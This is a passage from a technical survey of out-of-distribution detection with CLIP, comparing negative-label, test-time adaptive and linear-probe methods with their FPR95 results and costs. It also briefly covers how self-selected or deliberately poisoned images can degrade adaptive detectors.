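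The correction itself probably contributes little. The noise is so small that the subtracted term is almost a fixed fraction of the score's numerator. Without the noise, the corrected score within a group would rank images in the same order as the uncorrected one. That fits Peng and colleagues' finding that results are stable over a wide range of π and noise levels. The improvement more likely comes from choosing common, representative words over the most distant ones.

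These are the FPR95 values for each OOD set, all with CLIP-B/16 and ImageNet-1k as the known classes:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Debiased mining | 1.78% | 16.90% | 32.13% | 38.67% | 22.37% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 13.66% | 29.32% | 25.52% | 17.51% |
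| True OOD names supplied | 1.47% | 7.11% | 25.32% | 24.88% | 14.69% |

On iNaturalist and Textures, CSP does about as well as a list of the correct names. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in the scene photos, which often contain several things, some of which are ImageNet classes.

A larger encoder helps little. NegLabel's average FPR95 with ViT-L/14 is 24.81%, and CSP does slightly worse with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/16. On short lists of related classes, methods with negative labels make far fewer errors than MCM. NegLabel lowers FPR95 from 7.09% to 0.13% for the bird species of CUB-200, and from 32.58% to 12.84% for 100 ImageNet classes.

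### Negative labels that describe known images

If "dog" is a known class and "terrier" is among the negative labels, the detector will reject photos of terriers. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) found many such cases in CSP's list for ImageNet. A photo of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy", but 0.342 with "african daisy" and 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy". Those three labels alone give the photo a score of 0.03. CLIP tends to give the more specific name a higher similarity, even when that name is wrong. For the same reason, a beach photo matched "costa rica" and "tobago" better than "beach".

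NegRefine removes these labels with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B in the main experiments. The model checks whether each negative label is a proper noun, and then whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar class names. The first check removed 1,749 labels, about a fifth of the list, and the second removed 307. Ansari and colleagues found WordNet's own category hierarchy unreliable. For instance, it puts "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy".

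A second change deals with photos that really do match both kinds of label, such as a bee on a flower. "Bee" had a similarity of 0.302 with one such photo and the negative label "tickseed sunflower" had 0.319. The combined text "bee and tickseed sunflower" reached 0.344, which suggests that the bee is really there. NegRefine takes the five best known classes and the five best negative labels for each image, and joins them into 25 combined texts. With c_ij for the similarity of the text that joins class i and negative label j, the extra score is

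$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{c_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{c_{ij}/\tau}+e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

For the bee photo, this one pair gives 0.92. The final score is NegLabel's plus twice this number.

Ansari and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 30.12% for their method and 34.47% for CSP. Using only the label filter gave 31.88%, and using only the extra score gave 31.70%. These figures are not comparable with the table above, because Ansari and colleagues replaced three of the four standard OOD sets after finding that many of the images in them show an ImageNet class.

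The two parts need very different amounts of computation. The filter runs once per class list. Filtering CSP's list of about 8,500 labels takes at most about 76,000 short yes-or-no answers, or about two hours at ten answers per second. Three other open language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave almost the same detection results as the larger Qwen model.

The combined texts depend on the image, so the text encoder must run while the detector is in use. By a rough count, 25 passes through CLIP's text encoder at its full input length take about four times as many operations as encoding the image. Shorter inputs would reduce this to about as many as the image takes, and storing the embeddings of frequent pairs would save more. Users who care about speed could use only the filter, which gives more than half of the improvement and adds no computation per image.

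### Fewer labels, closer labels

Mining also removes the words that would help detect the hardest images. For a list of birds, "bat" is probably among the closest words in the dictionary, and NegLabel drops the closest 85%. In Ansari and colleagues' tests, keeping all of CSP's labels instead of the most distant 15% lowered FPR95 from 68.65% to 65.28% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from 64 OOD classes, but raised it from 1.54% to 5.85% on the plants of iNaturalist.

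*CLIPScope* (2024) uses both the words closest to the known classes and those farthest from them. The close words help with near-OOD images, but they are the most likely to be synonyms or subtypes of a known class, so a filter like NegRefine's would be useful. CLIPScope also adjusts the score for how likely each class is, as in Bayes' rule.

*Concept Matching with Agent* (CMA, 2024) doesn't use a dictionary. It adds a few neutral phrases to MCM's denominator, as in the score that Lee and colleagues used for their temperature tests. When an image matches no class name well, the neutral phrases get more weight. These phrases can't be subtypes of a known class, but they also can't identify what an unfamiliar image shows, such as a bat.

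*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models* (EOE, 2024) prompts a language model for classes that look similar to those on the user's list but are not on it. For owl, sparrow and heron, it might propose "bat". EOE's score includes a penalty for images that match the proposed classes. The language model runs only once for each new class list, so the compute per image stays close to MCM's.

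MM-OOD, a later method, uses a language model that also accepts images. For near-OOD detection, it gives the model photos of the known classes together with their names. For far-OOD detection, it generates pictures of the proposed outliers and uses them to refine the labels. Generating 1,000 pictures adds 1.3 GPU-hours of preparation at the 4.7 seconds per picture mentioned earlier, and the near-OOD approach can't be used without photos of the known classes.

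| Method | Inputs | Access to the model | Set-up | Added cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Class names, a captioning model | Embeddings | Seconds, once the captioner exists | A run of the captioning model |
| NegLabel | Class names, a word list | Embeddings | Minutes | About 1 millisecond |
| Debiased mining | Class names, a word list | Embeddings | Minutes | Same as NegLabel |
| CSP | Class names, a word list, 14 general nouns | Embeddings | Minutes | Same as NegLabel |
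| NegRefine | CSP's inputs, a language model | Embeddings, with the text encoder running during use | Up to 76,000 short answers | 25 text encodings |
| CLIPScope | Class names, a word list | Embeddings | Minutes | Almost none |
| CMA | Class names, a few neutral phrases | Embeddings | Seconds | Almost none |
| EOE | Class names, a language model | Embeddings | Language-model queries for each class list | Almost none |
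| MM-OOD | Class names, known-class photos, a multimodal language model, an image generator | Embeddings | Hours | Almost none |

### When the word list misses the domain

The standard OOD test sets show plants, landscapes, rooms and surfaces, and WordNet has words for nearly all of them. Jiang and colleagues consider it fair for the word list to contain names of test classes, since the list is large and nobody chose it for the test. But the good results depend on that coverage.

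Peng and colleagues ran NegLabel with a list of common English words in place of WordNet. On iNaturalist, FPR95 rose from 1.91% to 65.43%, about twice the error of MCM, which uses no negative labels. On SUN and Places, it stayed within four percentage points of the WordNet result. The difference may arise because a list of everyday words has many words for scenery but probably few names of plant species. Their own method reduced the error on iNaturalist only to 54.94%.

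Longer lists are no guarantee either. With article titles from Wikipedia as the source of words, Jiang and colleagues measured an average of 47.78%.

Medical and industrial images are likely to be harder still. For the factory that checks for forty known defects, the most important OOD image is one of a forty-first defect. A general dictionary may have no word for that defect, and if it does, the mining step will probably discard the word for being too close to the forty known names. The detector would then flag a photo of a lorry but accept the new defect. Even with the right word, detection may not improve, because CLIP has to connect the word with the picture, and Radford and colleagues found the model weak on specialised subjects such as tumours in tissue samples.

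Someone in such a field can write the negative labels by hand, which Jiang and colleagues suggest for developers who know what might turn up. A language model can draft the list, and a specialist can remove the synonyms and subtypes. It is worth testing the labels on a few dozen real images from outside the class list by looking at the best-matching negative label for each. If those labels are unrelated to the images, either the list lacks the right words or CLIP doesn't associate them with the images. Adding the correct words and retesting shows which.

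## Updating the detector from the images it receives in use

A user has to choose negative labels before knowing what the unfamiliar images will show. Once the detector is in use, it can collect the incoming images that look least like the known classes and use them as examples of what to reject, without anyone having to label them. For a bird classifier, these might be mostly bats and leaves in a nature reserve, but lorries beside a motorway.

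Detectors that use a fixed word list have a lot of room to improve by updating it from the images they receive. Zhang, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Matters*, measured how strongly each of NegLabel's 10,000 words matched the OOD photos in Places. A small number matched them well. Most matched the Places and ImageNet photos about equally, which made detection slightly worse. Some matched the ImageNet photos better, which made detection much worse.

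The four detectors below build on NegLabel, whose score is the share of softmax probability assigned to the known classes when the softmax also includes the negative labels. AdaNeg and the online method of Hu and colleagues build prototypes from images, while ANTS and TANL use the images to find better text.

### AdaNeg: a memory of past images

Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *AdaNeg*, store the embeddings of earlier images and compare new images with them. For ImageNet, the memory has a compartment for each of the 1,000 known classes and 10,000 negative labels. Each new image goes through five steps:

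1. Compute NegLabel's score.
2. If the score is below 0.25, file the embedding under the negative label it matches best. If it is 0.75 or higher, file it under the best-matching known class. Store nothing for scores in between.
3. Keep at most ten embeddings per label. When a compartment is full, replace the least certain embedding, but only if the new image's score is closer to 0 or 1.
4. Build a prototype for every label from its stored embeddings and its text embedding.
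5. Apply NegLabel's formula to these prototypes and add a tenth of the result to the ordinary NegLabel score.

Step 4 has two versions. A task-level prototype is the plain average of the vectors in the compartment, so it is the same for every new image. A sample-level prototype gives more weight to the stored images that resemble the new one. With v for the new image and m for the vectors stored under label i, including its text embedding, it is

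$$c_i=\operatorname{norm}\Big(\sum_{l}e^{-5.5\,(1-v\cdot m_{i,l})}\,m_{i,l}\Big)$$

where norm rescales a vector to length 1. Suppose the compartment for "lorry" contains a photo with a similarity of 0.8 to the new image, another with 0.5, and the word itself with 0.25. The weights are 0.33, 0.064 and 0.016, so the closest photo counts about five times as much as the other photo and twenty times as much as the word.

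Task-level and sample-level prototypes perform about equally well. On a set of far-OOD images, AUROC was 96.20% with task-level prototypes and 96.35% with sample-level ones, compared with 94.85% for NegLabel. The final method uses sample-level prototypes and averages an FPR95 of 18.92% on the four standard sets, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel. CSP, a method from the same year that uses a fixed word list, did better, at 17.51%. Newer methods have since outperformed both.

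The memory becomes useful after relatively few images. In a test with ImageNet and SUN, AdaNeg had an FPR95 of 10.12% on a stream of 900 images, compared with 20.44% for NegLabel. With 90,000 images, AdaNeg's FPR95 fell to 9.50%. The stored embeddings take up 215 MB. On a V100 with batches of 256, AdaNeg processes 476 images per second and MCM processes 625, so AdaNeg takes 0.5 milliseconds longer per image.

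### Learning the prototypes online

The method of Hu and colleagues keeps one prototype per label and adjusts it slightly as images arrive, without storing the images. The prototypes start as the text embeddings of the 1,000 class names and NegLabel's 10,000 words. The method updates the known-class prototypes when NegLabel's score for an image is at least 0.95 and the OOD prototypes when the score is at most 0.05. Images with scores in between change nothing.

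Each update is one step of gradient descent, with CLIP's own prediction as the target. For an image v, the prototype of label k becomes

$$w_k\leftarrow\operatorname{norm}\Big(w_k+\frac{\rho}{\kappa\sqrt{c}}\,(P_k-\pi_k)\,v\Big)$$

P is the label's probability under the original text embeddings, and π is its probability under the current prototypes, computed at a higher temperature, κ = 0.05. ρ is 0.1, and c is the number of images that have updated this group of prototypes. A prototype moves towards the image if the prototype's probability is below the target, and away from the image otherwise.

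With the three-bird list, suppose the first trusted image is the owl photo from the MCM example:

| Prototype | Similarity before | Target probability | Current probability | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0.30 | 99.95% | 73% | 0.66 |
| Sparrow | 0.22 | 0.03% | 15% | −0.08 |
| Heron | 0.21 | 0.01% | 12% | −0.03 |

The first step is very large, but the hundredth trusted image has only one tenth of the first one's effect, and the ten-thousandth has one hundredth. Because c counts the trusted images of all known classes together, a class that first appears late in the stream keeps a prototype close to its text embedding.

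The average FPR95 is 12.79%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points over ten runs. The smallest CLIP model tested, which has a ResNet-50 image encoder, has an FPR95 of 15.88%.

Hu and colleagues' method added 107 seconds of computation across the four tests on an A800 graphics card, not counting the image encoder. If each test includes the 50,000 ImageNet images, this is about 0.45 milliseconds per image. They list a total of 193 seconds for AdaNeg, but their four times for it add up to 162, which makes their method about 1.5 times as fast rather than 1.8. They also report that AdaNeg uses twice as much memory as their method, but by my count of the stored vectors the gap is larger, since one embedding per label takes about 23 MB and AdaNeg's developers report 215 MB.

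### Does the theory explain the gain?

Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to closing the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's text and image embeddings. Their lower bound on this gap falls to zero when the text prototypes lie inside the space the image embeddings span, as they almost certainly do for a set as large as ImageNet. They acknowledge this condition but don't measure how much of CLIP's text embeddings lies outside that space.

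They cite earlier evidence that text and image embeddings form separate clusters, but this is a weaker property. In a plane, points near (1, 0) and points near (0, 1) form separate clusters, yet two points in different directions from either cluster span the whole plane. A large distance between text and image prototypes also need not harm detection. If every text prototype differed from the best image prototype for its class by the same vector, all of a photo's similarities would shift by the same amount, which would not change the softmax output.

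Their test with only class names and no negative labels is better support, though its average gain of 13 points was uneven. On iNaturalist's plant images, FPR95 fell from 32.20% to 7.45%. On Places, it fell only from 46.20% to 44.17%, and AUROC worsened from 90.31% to 88.61%.

Another theorem concerns regret, which is the total loss along the stream minus the loss of the best fixed prototypes chosen in hindsight. For M prototypes and N images, with ε as the largest possible gradient, the proof gives

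$$\text{regret}\le\Big(\frac{2M}{\rho}+\epsilon^2\rho\Big)\sqrt{N}$$

The average regret per image therefore shrinks as the stream grows. But the loss measures disagreement with CLIP's predictions, not detection errors. If CLIP classifies a bat as an owl with high confidence, prototypes that repeat the mistake have a low loss.

The bound is also too loose to be informative. With the 10,000 OOD prototypes, its first term is 200,000√N. The loss on a single image can't exceed about 49 at this temperature, so the bound guarantees nothing until the stream has included more than 16 million trusted OOD images.

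The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that rescaling a vector to length 1 never moves it farther from another vector of length 1. Projection onto a convex set has this "non-expansive" property, but a sphere is not convex. For example, the point (0, 0.5) is 1.12 away from (1, 0), but after rescaling to (0, 1) it is 1.41 away.

The assumption holds for updates that lengthen a prototype, as the owl's update did, but can fail for updates that shorten one. In the example, the sparrow and heron prototypes shrank to a length of 0.98 before rescaling. The argument would work for the solid ball, which is convex, but the algorithm would then be slightly different. The measured results don't depend on the proof.

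### Better text from live images

In *ANTS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a multimodal language model, one that accepts images, to write negative labels from the images the detector receives. They first discard recent images with high NegLabel scores, then select a fixed share of the rest, taking those with the lowest scores. They ask the language model to describe each selected image in under eight words without naming the class that CLIP predicted. One resulting label is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky".

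General descriptions don't help much with look-alikes, because they can fit both a known object and a similar unlisted one. For these, the method finds the known classes that CLIP has predicted most often for recent images. It then prompts the model for the names of five other classes that resemble both the image and the predicted class. Using only the frequently predicted classes avoids thousands of irrelevant labels.

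ANTS computes a NegLabel-type score with each set of labels and mixes the two. If the suspicious images average a score of a with the sentences and b with the look-alike names, the sentences get the weight

$$\lambda=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, λ is 0.69, so the set that rejects the suspicious images more strongly gets more weight. The user doesn't need to know in advance whether to expect near-OOD or far-OOD images.

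Zhang, Varma and colleagues' method, TANL (test-time activated negative labels), needs no language model. It chooses from about 70,000 dictionary words according to how well they match recent images:

1. Keep two queues of 300 embeddings each, one of images that were confidently known and one of images that were confidently OOD. At the start, fill them with embeddings of class names and of random noise.
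2. For each word, compute the average softmax probability it receives on each queue. This is the word's activation.
3. Subtract the activation on known images from the activation on OOD images, and use the 1,000 words with the largest difference as negative labels.

The words chosen for the Textures set include "grating" and "polka dot", and those for iNaturalist include "western poison oak". The selection also gives the current batch a weight of 5%.

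The score averages NegLabel's formula over lists of increasing length, so the best word counts in every list and the last word in only one. With n₁ as the similarity to the best word and s_k as the similarity to class k, it is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sum_{k}e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

TANL's average FPR95 is 9.81%, which is 15.6 points below NegLabel's. Most of the gain comes from choosing better words, which give 12.91% even with NegLabel's score and no groups or weighting.

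| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| AdaNeg | 0.59% | 9.50% | 34.34% | 31.27% | 18.92% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.50% | 5.00% | 28.55% | 17.12% | 12.79% |
| ANTS | 0.54% | 5.43% | 20.21% | 18.52% | 11.20% |
| TANL | 0.42% | 3.53% | 21.90% | 13.38% | 9.81% |

TANL compares images only with text, yet it makes fewer errors than the image-based prototypes of Hu and colleagues. Its error rate is also lower than the 14.69% that Jiang and colleagues measured when they supplied the true names of the OOD classes.

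TANL still depends on the words in its dictionary and on how well CLIP represents them. With chest X-rays as the known images and CT scans as the OOD images, FPR95 was 39.06% for TANL and 100% for both NegLabel and AdaNeg.

| Method | Inputs | Access to the model | Set-up | Added cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | Class names, a word list, live images | Embeddings | Minutes | About 0.5 milliseconds |
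| Hu and colleagues | Class names, a word list, live images | Embeddings | Minutes | About 0.5 milliseconds |
| ANTS | Class names, a word list, live images, a multimodal language model | Embeddings, with the text encoder running during use | Minutes | Language-model calls for some images |
| TANL | Class names, a word list, live images | Embeddings | Minutes | About 0.3 milliseconds in batches of 256 |

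All these error rates come from a test that favors updating. The test presents each OOD set separately, so the detector receives thousands of OOD images of one kind, such as plants or textures, and between one in six and one in ten of all images is OOD. In real use, OOD images may be rarer and more varied.

### Mistakes that feed on themselves

A detector that selects its own examples will sometimes store an image of a known class as OOD. These errors can compound if the stored images affect the score used to select later ones. AdaNeg and the method of Hu and colleagues avoid this by selecting images with NegLabel's score, which the stored images don't affect. A wrongly stored image still makes the detector worse, but it doesn't make further selection errors more likely.

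TANL selects images with its own updated score, which helps while the score is good. When Zhang, Varma and colleagues fixed the selection score at its starting state, FPR95 on a set of far-OOD images rose from 17.21% to 19.04%. But a poor score can select the wrong images and so stay poor. They tested this by deliberately misfiling images from the first batch of 256. Performance fell as the share of errors grew, and when that share passed 80%, TANL did worse than NegLabel. The test covers errors in the first batch only, so it is weak evidence of how a detector would perform if it kept misfiling one particular class.

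ANTS also tolerates some errors in which images it treats as OOD. Its far-OOD AUROC was 96.10% when 10% of those images were really in-distribution, and 93.56% when 90% were.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives a simple model of how such errors grow. Let r be the share of stored "OOD" examples that are really known images. The chance that the next stored example is wrong is roughly a + br, where a is the error rate of a clean memory and b measures how much existing errors encourage new ones. If b is below 1, the share settles where it equals that chance:

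$$r^*=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

If b is 1 or more, the memory eventually contains only errors. Balachandran measured b at about 0.95 for detectors that store a fixed share of each batch. At 0.95, a clean-memory error rate of 1% grows to 20%, and a rate of 4% grows to 80%. If b were 0.5, the 4% rate would grow to 8%.

Updating can damage classification in a similar way. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a model's initial bias toward certain classes can grow over the stream of images until its predictions collapse.

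A user can check for these errors by looking at what the detector has stored. With AdaNeg, this requires saving the images along with their embeddings. With TANL, the user only has to read the top-ranked words, where a word for a known class may indicate an error.

### Streams with few unfamiliar images

Errors matter most when OOD images are rare. Suppose a stream has 1.28 million known images and 1,280 OOD ones, and 1% of the known images get a low enough NegLabel score to enter the OOD memory. Then 12,800 known images enter it, ten times the number of OOD images in the stream.

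Zhang and Zhang tested AdaNeg with different mixtures of ImageNet and SUN images:

| Known images per OOD image | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
| 10 | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 100 | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 1,000 | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, plain AdaNeg was worse than the method it was meant to improve. The adaptive gap estimates the share of known images among the last 10,000 and makes it harder to store the rarer kind. If the estimate is 99%, the score below which an image enters the OOD memory drops from 0.25 to 0.005, and if it is 100%, no image enters.

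Rules that store a fixed share of every batch are riskier, because they add to the OOD memory even when a batch contains no OOD images. Balachandran tested such a rule on 96 combinations of image, text and document data, with OOD items arriving in bursts. When at most 10% of items were OOD, updating the detector lowered its AUROC by 16 points on average, and over 90% of the items in the "OOD" memory were known ones. When 1% were OOD, updating made detection worse in all 96 combinations.

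The size of the loss may not carry over to CLIP detectors with negative labels, since these were detectors of other kinds. But two of the CLIP methods have a similar weakness. ANTS takes a fixed share of the images that remain after its first filter. By default, TANL sets its cut-off by splitting recent scores into two groups, and it would find two groups even if every image were from known classes. TANL's published tests don't vary the proportion of OOD images.

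Balachandran addresses this by judging every candidate against a fixed set of known examples that the stream can't change. In the main tests, the share of errors in the memory never exceeded 11.1%. However, the detector ranks images exactly as it would without updating, so it is safer than an uncontrolled one but not more accurate. It also needs a sample of known images, which someone with only class names doesn't have.

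### Image order and drifting scores

The usual experiments shuffle known and OOD images together. Two of the papers also tried extreme orders, with these average FPR95 values:

| Order of images | Hu and colleagues | TANL |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 12.79% | 9.81% |
| All known images first | 13.28% | 16.47% |
| All OOD images first | 13.75% | 16.73% |
| One OOD set after another | 12.60% to 13.50% | 9.99% to 10.68% |

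TANL's published average for one of the four sequences behind the last row is 11.68%, but the individual results average 10.68%, which is the figure used here.

TANL does better when known and OOD images are mixed than when they are not, probably because its negative labels keep changing. If all the known images come first, the detector scores them before it has received any OOD images, and by the time it scores the OOD images it is effectively a different detector. Hu and colleagues compare TANL's result on each order with AdaNeg's result on shuffled images, so their test doesn't show how AdaNeg would perform on the other orders.

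Updates change the scores, so a threshold chosen beforehand would no longer accept the same share of known images. In the example above, one update raised the owl photo's similarity to its class from 0.30 to 0.66. Published FPR95 figures don't reflect this problem because researchers compute the threshold after the stream has ended, using all the scores and the true labels.

The symptom of a faulty update is a change in the share of flagged images when the kind of images coming in hasn't changed. AdaNeg and the method of Hu and colleagues already compute NegLabel's fixed score for every image, so a user can log it alongside the updated score and investigate when the two diverge.

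A detector that is never updated can also raise more false alarms over time. Balachandran set thresholds to flag 10% of known images, but they flagged 19.4% in use because the known images had changed since calibration. Unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell why more images are being flagged, because a shift in the known images can look exactly like an influx of OOD images that resemble unusual known ones. If 5% of the stream is OOD images of this kind, a detector guaranteed to keep false alarms to at most 10% under either explanation can catch at most 69% of them.

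*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which people check every flagged image and a small random sample of the accepted ones. The system uses their labels to adjust the threshold and keep the share of accepted OOD images below a limit. *ASAT* (2025) adapts the score as well as the threshold.

### Deliberate poisoning

Anyone who can submit images can also try to influence the updates. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that a small share of crafted images in the stream was enough to degrade a model significantly. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies attacks that spoil the results of harmless users who submit images later. *MedBN* (2024) tested earlier defences, found their effect limited, and proposed another.

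These attacks targeted models that adapt to incoming data to classify better, not CLIP detectors with negative labels, so the evidence is indirect. But the mechanism would be similar. An attacker who wanted a system to reject owls could submit pictures that NegLabel confidently scores as OOD but whose embeddings are close to those of owls.

The first images would be the most useful to an attacker in the method of Hu and colleagues, because the first updates are the largest. A user can reduce this risk by starting with images from a trusted source. TANL removes old images from its queues, so the effects of an attack would fade after it stopped, unless the selection score had already gone wrong.

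### Is it still post hoc?

None of the four detectors changes CLIP's encoders, so they all fit the usual definition of a post hoc method, and none needs labelled images. The label "post hoc" is least convincing for the method of Hu and colleagues, which adjusts 5.6 million values by gradient descent (11,000 prototypes of 512 numbers each). LoCoOp, a prompt-learning method that they list among those requiring training, learns about 8,000 values. The real difference is that LoCoOp learns from labelled images before use, while their method learns from CLIP's own predictions during use.

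*TTL* (2026) trains prompt vectors on the images the detector receives in use. It treats the detector's own judgments as labels and filters out the unreliable ones. Training prompts requires passing gradients through the text encoder, so customers who receive only embeddings can't use the method.

Whether a detector stays the same after the tests matters to the person who has to approve it. MCM and NegLabel give the same photo the same score every time, but an updating detector's score depends on the images that came before, so two servers that share the traffic can give the same photo different scores.

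One compromise is to stop updating after a limited period. AdaNeg had achieved most of its gain after 900 images, and TANL's results levelled off at around 10,000 on a set of near-OOD images. A user could run the updates on a few thousand images, inspect the stored examples, freeze the prototypes or words, and only then set the threshold. The detector would no longer adapt to new kinds of OOD images, but the user could repeat the procedure and test the new version before switching to it.

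## Using labelled images while the encoder stays frozen

The detectors described so far need no labelled images. A user who has labelled photos of the known classes can train a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings, or record where the embeddings of each class lie. The labels also let the user apply post hoc scores designed for ordinary classifiers.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

An ordinary image classifier ends in a layer that turns the image's features v into one raw output per class, z_k = w_k · v + b_k. Training sets the weights w_k and the offsets b_k. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score both start from these outputs:

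$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature T is usually 1. Suppose a classifier outputs 12, 4 and 3 for owl, sparrow and heron on the owl photo, and 5, −3 and −4 on the lorry photo. MSP is 0.9995 for both photos, because the gaps between the outputs are the same. The energy scores are about 12 and 5, so a threshold of 8 separates them.

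ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features before the final layer and then usually compute the energy score. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, which OOD images tend to produce. ASH sets the smallest values to zero, often about 90% of all values, and its best versions also adjust the rest. SCALE multiplies all of an image's features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones. All three need a trained classifier and access to its last layer.

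ReAct and ASH greatly improve OOD detection on an ordinary classifier. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *SeTAR* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists an average FPR95 of 58.41% for the energy score, 31.43% for ReAct and 22.73% for the best version of ASH. According to the paper, such methods do little for plain CLIP because they rely on known and OOD images producing clearly different feature values, which happens much less in CLIP than in a network trained on the known classes. The sign of the values may matter too. A ResNet's final features are never negative, whereas CLIP's embeddings mix positive and negative values, so the totals that ASH and SCALE use are less informative.

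### Scores from distances

Other scores measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of known images. For the Mahalanobis distance, the user computes the average embedding μ_k of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the embeddings spread around their class averages. The score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_k\,(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)$$

The inverse matrix divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. If known embeddings typically deviate by 0.1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, a shift of 0.05 adds 0.25 to the distance along the first direction and 25 along the second.

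A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the image's distance to each class average and subtracts its distance to the average of the whole dataset. The second distance uses the covariance of all the embeddings together. Directions that carry no information about the class add about the same amount to both distances, so their contributions largely cancel out.

The nearest-neighbour score is the cosine similarity between a new image and the closest stored known image, or the k-th closest. Using the k-th closest reduces the influence of a single stray image. The score assumes nothing about the shape of the classes and needs no labels.

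ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a distance with a classifier's outputs. It finds the directions in which known embeddings vary most, and measures the length r(v) of the part of the new embedding that lies outside them. A constant α, estimated from known images, puts this length on the same scale as the classifier's outputs. The result serves as the output of an extra class that stands for "something else":

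$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=-\frac{e^{\alpha r(v)}}{e^{\alpha r(v)}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For a fine-tuned model, distance-based scores can detect OOD inputs much better than output-based scores. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet against five OOD sets, two of them near-OOD. FPR95 was 55.2% with MSP and 65.3% with the highest raw output, which behaves much like the energy score, but only 41.1% with nearest neighbours and 41.7% with ViM. The study that found every fine-tuned CLIP worse than the zero-shot model used only MSP, so a distance score might have narrowed the gap.

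### The price of a linear probe

MSP, energy and ViM all need a trained classifier. The cheapest is a linear probe, which takes three steps:

1. Run every labelled image through the encoder once.
2. Store the embeddings.
3. Train the layer on the stored embeddings.

The first step takes almost all the time. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) measured how many images per second one GPU can encode. The table uses these speeds to estimate the cost of encoding ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at $1.38 per A100-hour.

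| Image encoder | Images per second | Time for ImageNet | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1,382 | 15 minutes | $0.40 |
| ViT-L/16 | 475 | 45 minutes | $1.00 |
| ViT-H/14 | 183 | 1.9 hours | $2.70 |
| ViT-G/14 | 78 | 4.6 hours | $6.30 |

CLIP's large model is a ViT-L/14, which has about 30% more patches than a ViT-L/16, so it would take roughly an hour. These times assume that the processor decodes images fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Decoding 1,400 photos per second probably takes ten or more cores, and with fewer cores the run would take longer.

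The stored embeddings take 2.6 GB for a ViT-B/16. The layer has 513,000 parameters, one weight for each pair of embedding value (512) and class (1,000), plus an offset per class. Adaloglou and colleagues trained it for 100 passes in batches of 8,192, or about 16,000 steps. Each step is one small matrix multiplication and its gradient, so training should take minutes. The ensemble method *COOkeD* uses 20 passes.

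Training a probe on a ViT-L/14 takes about one GPU-hour, compared with an estimated 230 to 1,000 for fine-tuning the same model on ImageNet. Adding a class later requires embedding the new photos and retraining the probe.

### How well a probe detects

Ming and colleagues also trained probes on the smaller CLIP-B, and there too the choice of score decides whether a probe beats MCM. The table gives averages over the four standard sets:

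| Detector | FPR95, CLIP-B | FPR95, CLIP-L |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, no training | 42.74% | 38.17% |
| Probe with MSP | 59.89% | 53.71% |
| Probe with energy | 35.92% | 29.42% |

With the energy score, the probe beats MCM by 7 to 9 points. On CLIP-L the gain comes mostly from iNaturalist (10.62% versus 28.38% for MCM) and Textures (44.35% versus 59.88%), while on SUN the probe is slightly worse. The probe also raises CLIP-B's ImageNet accuracy from 67.01% to 79.39%.

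The gain in detection is less dependable than the gain in accuracy. Adaloglou and colleagues also trained probes and scored them with energy, averaging 43.97% for ViT-B and 34.32% for ViT-L on the same four sets. Their ViT-B probe is thus no better than Ming and colleagues' MCM. The training recipe may explain the difference, but neither team varied it systematically. Larger encoders did better, averaging 26.06% for ViT-H and 25.07% for ViT-G.

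Adaloglou and colleagues conclude that probing beats fine-tuning, by an average of 7.3 AUROC points for ViT-H across five OOD sets. However, they scored the probes with energy and the fine-tuned models with MSP, which they found to be the worst score for a probe, so part of the advantage may come from the score. Energy might not have helped the fine-tuned models, judging by Janiak and colleagues' result for the highest raw output, but nearest neighbours or ViM probably would have.

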